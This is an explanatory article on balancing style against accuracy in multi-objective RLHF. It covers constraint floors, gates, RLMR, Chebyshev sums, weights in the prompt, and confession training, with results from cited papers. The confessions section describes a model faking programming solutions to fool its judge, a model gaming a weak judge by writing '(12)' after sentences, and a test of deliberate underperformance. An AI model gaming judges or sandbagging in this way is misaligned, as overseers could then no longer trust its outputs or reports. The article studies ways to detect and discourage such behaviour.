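Researchers call this constrained RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual method trains the policy on style + λ · (accuracy − b), where λ is a number called a multiplier, and adjusts λ after each step:

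λ ← max( 0, λ + s · (b − average accuracy) )

Here s is the step size. If the floor b is 0.9, accuracy is 0.5 and s is 0.5, λ rises by 0.2. λ keeps rising while accuracy is below the floor, falls when accuracy is above it, and never drops below zero.

The policy and the multiplier can oscillate as each adjusts to the other. λ keeps rising while accuracy recovers, so λ overshoots and then falls too far. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers, in which ordinary updates oscillated without settling even though the reference model was already the best policy that met the floor. A good average over the run is of little use to a developer, who deploys the model from the end of training.

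Their remedy adjusts λ using a forecast of the shortfall, calculated as twice the latest shortfall minus the previous one. If accuracy was 0.4 below the floor and is now 0.3 below, λ changes as if the shortfall were 0.2, so it changes more slowly as accuracy recovers. They prove that a version of this method, which also updates the policy with a forecast, converges to the best permitted policy when the policy can represent any distribution. For a real network, they prove only that it gets close to the best permitted policy, and the proof needs further assumptions.

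Li and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward for helpfulness and a floor on safety. The method met the floor and stayed competitive on helpfulness, while the ordinary method ended up less safe. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so smaller steps might have closed the safety gap. They also scored the results with the reward models used in training, and they didn't test style.

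The floor applies to the average over all prompts. A model that is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the other 10% meets a floor of 0.9, even if the 10% are the medical questions. A developer can set a separate floor for medical prompts, but then has to measure accuracy on them separately.

### Is a floor a weight in disguise?

If λ is held at one value, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

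π_ref(y|x) · exp( (style + λ · accuracy) / β )

This is the solution for an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of λ on accuracy. The floor is equivalent to some value of λ if Slater's condition holds, which requires at least one policy to exceed every floor. In the idealised case, the objection is right about the finished model, because a developer who already knew the final λ could use it as a fixed weight and get the same result.

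But nobody knows the final λ in advance, because it depends on the model and the data. In the earlier four-answer example, reference model A's accurate answers were rarely polished, while model B's usually were. With a style weight of 2 and β at 1, meeting a 90% accuracy floor requires a λ of about 3.2 for A and 1.2 for B. Using B's value as a fixed weight for A would leave A only about 55% accurate. If the floor is 70%, B's λ is zero, because training B for style alone already makes it 73% accurate.

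The multiplier λ also changes during training. If the policy learns a new way to improve style that reduces accuracy, λ rises, whereas a fixed weight stays the same. If the model can't reach the floor, λ keeps growing and style loses nearly all its influence.

The equivalence means that a floor still rewards some errors. In this example, model A makes fewer errors when it reaches 90% accuracy, but about 97% of its wrong answers are polished, compared with 65% of its correct ones.

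### Paying for style only when the answer is correct

A gate adds the style reward only if the accuracy reward reaches a set threshold. With a gate that requires every claim to be correct, the polished answer that gives twelve gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, while the plain one gets 3.2. The polished answer's reward stays below 3 no matter how many true claims it adds. No fixed weights can do this, because a weighted sum adds the same amount for a point of polish whether the answer is right or wrong.

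In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length did little to make the model prioritise correctness. They then tested a gate, which gave DeepSeek-R1-7B the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only when its final answer was right. The table shows percentages for two tests based on American school competitions. GDPO is the method that normalises each reward separately.

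| Training | AIME, correct | AIME, too long | AMC, correct | AMC, too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 57.2 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 0.3 |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7 | 12.3 | 85.9 | 3.8 |

With GDPO, adding the gate raised accuracy on AIME from below the starting model's to above it, but also led to more overlong answers. On the other three tests, accuracy changed by about one point or less, but overlong answers became more common, rising from 0.4% to 6.2% on one of them. The weight on length also became more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

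These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy case for a gate, where a program can count tokens and compare the final number with a known answer. Medical advice has no such answer to check against. A gate also provides no style training on questions the model never gets right, though this may not matter much because developers have little reason to improve the style of wrong answers.

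### Raising the penalty until violations lose

RLMR, which a team led by Tencent researchers developed for creative writing, adjusts the balance between two rewards for every group of answers. One model scores the quality of the writing and another checks whether an answer meets all the constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit. Before GRPO calculates the advantages, RLMR subtracts a penalty δ from each answer that breaks a constraint:

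δ ≥ ( n · r_max + n · γ − Σ r_i ) / ( n − k )

The group has n answers, of which k break a constraint. Σ r_i is the sum of their writing scores, r_max is the highest score among the answers that break a constraint, and γ is how far those answers must fall below the group's average. In the example in *RLMR*, three answers have scores totaling 19, and the one that breaks a constraint scores 8. With γ at 1, the penalty δ is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. It lowers the score of the answer that breaks a constraint to 4 and the group's average to 5, so that answer's advantage is negative and training discourages it.

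A gate on a non-negative reward has the same effect but gives failing answers no credit for writing quality, whereas RLMR still ranks them by quality. When every answer in a group fails, n − k is zero and the penalty is undefined, so RLMR discards the group.

The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-32B. ComplexBench and IFEval both test instruction-following, and their scores are percentages.

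| Training | Writing score | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Constraint check alone | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Equal-weight average of both rewards | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

The abstract of *RLMR* reports a rise on IFEval from 83.36% to 86.65%, measured against the untrained model. The gain over the fixed sum is 2.6 points. With about 500 prompts, that difference could be due to chance, although RLMR also beat the fixed sum on IFEval with three other models, by 2.2 to 4.6 points. The researchers tried the fixed sum only with equal weights, so tuned weights might have done better.

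The abstract also reports that RLMR had a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by human experts, but it doesn't identify the baseline, and the human evaluation section omits the figure. On the 200 writing tasks in that section, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained on the writing reward alone and 33.5% of comparisons with the fixed sum, with ties counted separately. Since 72.75% of 200 is 145.5, the abstract's figure probably counts ties as half a win or averages several comparisons. It shouldn't be read as a win rate over the fixed sum. The paper also gives two automatic writing scores for the model trained on the writing reward alone, 6.35 in the text and 7.05 in the table.

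The constraints in this work concern length, format and required content. One task was to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with set sentences at the start and end of the body. The model trained only for writing quality wrote warmly but left out the opening sentence, while the model trained on a fixed sum included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them. Neither problem involves a false claim, so a developer who wanted to use RLMR to prevent false medical claims would have to replace the constraint check with a fact-checker.

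### Scoring by the worst objective

Another option is a Chebyshev sum, which despite its name doesn't add anything up. It judges an answer or a model by its largest weighted shortfall:

minimise  max over k of  w_k · ( z_k − r_k )

Here z_k is the best achievable score on objective k. This rule can pick compromises that a weighted sum misses. Of the three models described earlier, which scored (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), no weighted sum selected the balanced one. With equal weights and a best score of 0.9 on each objective, the largest unweighted shortfall is 0.7 for the first two models and 0.4 for the balanced one, so this rule selects the balanced model.

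However, favouring balanced scores doesn't reliably protect truth. In the first pair of paracetamol answers, with weights of 3 and 1 and a best score of 1 on both objectives, the plain answer's largest weighted shortfall is 0.8, for its lack of polish. The polished answer's is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, for its wrong dose, so the rule prefers the wrong answer. A Chebyshev sum measures curtness and falsehood on the same scale, and the weights still determine how much of one counts as equal to the other.

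Training only on whichever objective is currently worst can make updates change abruptly, since a different objective can become the worst at any moment. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a similar problem with training only on the set of weights for which a policy performs worst.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A developer may not want to settle on one set of weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train a single policy that reads the weights in its prompt. At each step their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

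1. It draws a random set of weights and writes them before the user's request, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. The policy generates two answers, and a separate reward model scores them on each objective.
3. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO loss.

MO-ODPO trains with random weights in the prompt, so changing those weights after training changes the balance without another run. In tests with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, it gave better trade-offs than most of the alternatives, both for helpfulness against harmlessness and for summary quality against factual consistency. How the random weights were chosen mattered a lot. When they were mostly extreme, the policy trained for helpfulness and harmlessness could favor either one but not balance the two. When they were close to equal, the summary policy gave much the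 same balance whatever weights were in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the results but don't guarantee them.

The method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, published in October 2026, shifts the draws of weights during training towards those on which the current policy earns the lowest weighted reward. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate policies and 18.53 for averaging the parameters of two. Its trade-offs were the best on most tasks, and they remained ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness when reward models not used in training scored the answers. However, reward may be low at some weights because the objectives conflict most there, not because the policy has had too little training, and extra training on those weights would then be partly wasted.

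One task rewarded summaries for both quality and faithfulness to the original post. The two reward models scored answers almost independently, so their scores conflicted little, and many settings of the weights gave results that another setting beat on both measures.

Each setting of the prompt still corresponds to a weighted sum, so good style can still offset a false claim. The prompt also lets whoever writes it lower the weight on honesty. A developer could prevent this by letting users adjust only the style weights.

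### Rewarding honesty on a separate output

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed keeping honesty out of the weighted sum. After the model answers, a further prompt asks it for a "confession", which lists what a good answer should have done, says whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the model keeps the reward its answer earned even if it admits in the confession that the answer was bad. Because the two rewards apply to different pieces of text, style and honesty don't have to be weighted against each other.

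The case for expecting honest confessions is that admitting a fault is easier than hiding one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on the task. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be achievable, since the model can point to exactly what it did.

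An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The prompts set the number of words for each sentence, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting sentences of the wrong length as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, training generally made the model more likely to admit its faults. One exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse, though most of the apparent failures were borderline cases.

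A confession doesn't correct the answer, so a user who asks about paracetamol would still read "twelve" unless the developer used the confession to block or rewrite the reply. Barak and colleagues also find that confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it has knowingly broken a rule. If the model believes the limit is twelve, an honest confession will report no error, so confessions provide a training signal for honesty but do little for truthfulness.

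Developers have to keep the reward for the answer separate from the reward for the confession. If they lower the answer's reward whenever the confession admits a fault, they penalise the model for confessing. The judge also has to recognise subtle faults, or a model may earn the full confession reward by admitting only to trivial ones.

### What each method needs

The table sets out what a developer has to supply beyond the scores and weights of an ordinary sum.

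| Method | Can style still make up for a false claim? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Yes in a single answer, but average accuracy can't stay below the floor | A minimum the model can reach, and a step size for λ |
| Gate | No, if the checker is right | A threshold for correctness, and some correct answers during training |
| RLMR, with a fact-checker | No, if the checker is right | A pass or fail for each answer, and groups that contain both |
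| Chebyshev sum | Yes | A best achievable score for each objective |
| Weights in the prompt | Yes | A rule for choosing the weights to train on |
| Confessions | Yes, in the answer itself | A judge for the confessions, and a way to act on them |

Floors, gates and RLMR depend most heavily on a reliable measure of correctness. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy question that the policy gets right 90% of the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a hard question that it gets right 10% of the time, about 49% are wrong, and a gate gives all of those the full reward for style. Training also strongly rewards wrong answers that the checker accepts, so their share can grow.

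Failures are harder to notice with a floor. If a checker passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a model with 80% accuracy scores 90%, which meets a 90% floor, so λ stops rising. A developer can catch this by having experts check a sample of answers throughout training. For facts with a trusted reference, such as a maximum dose, a gate is the simplest protection. Where the only checker is a judge model with unknown errors, a plain sum with a high accuracy weight may be nearly as safe and is much easier to tune.
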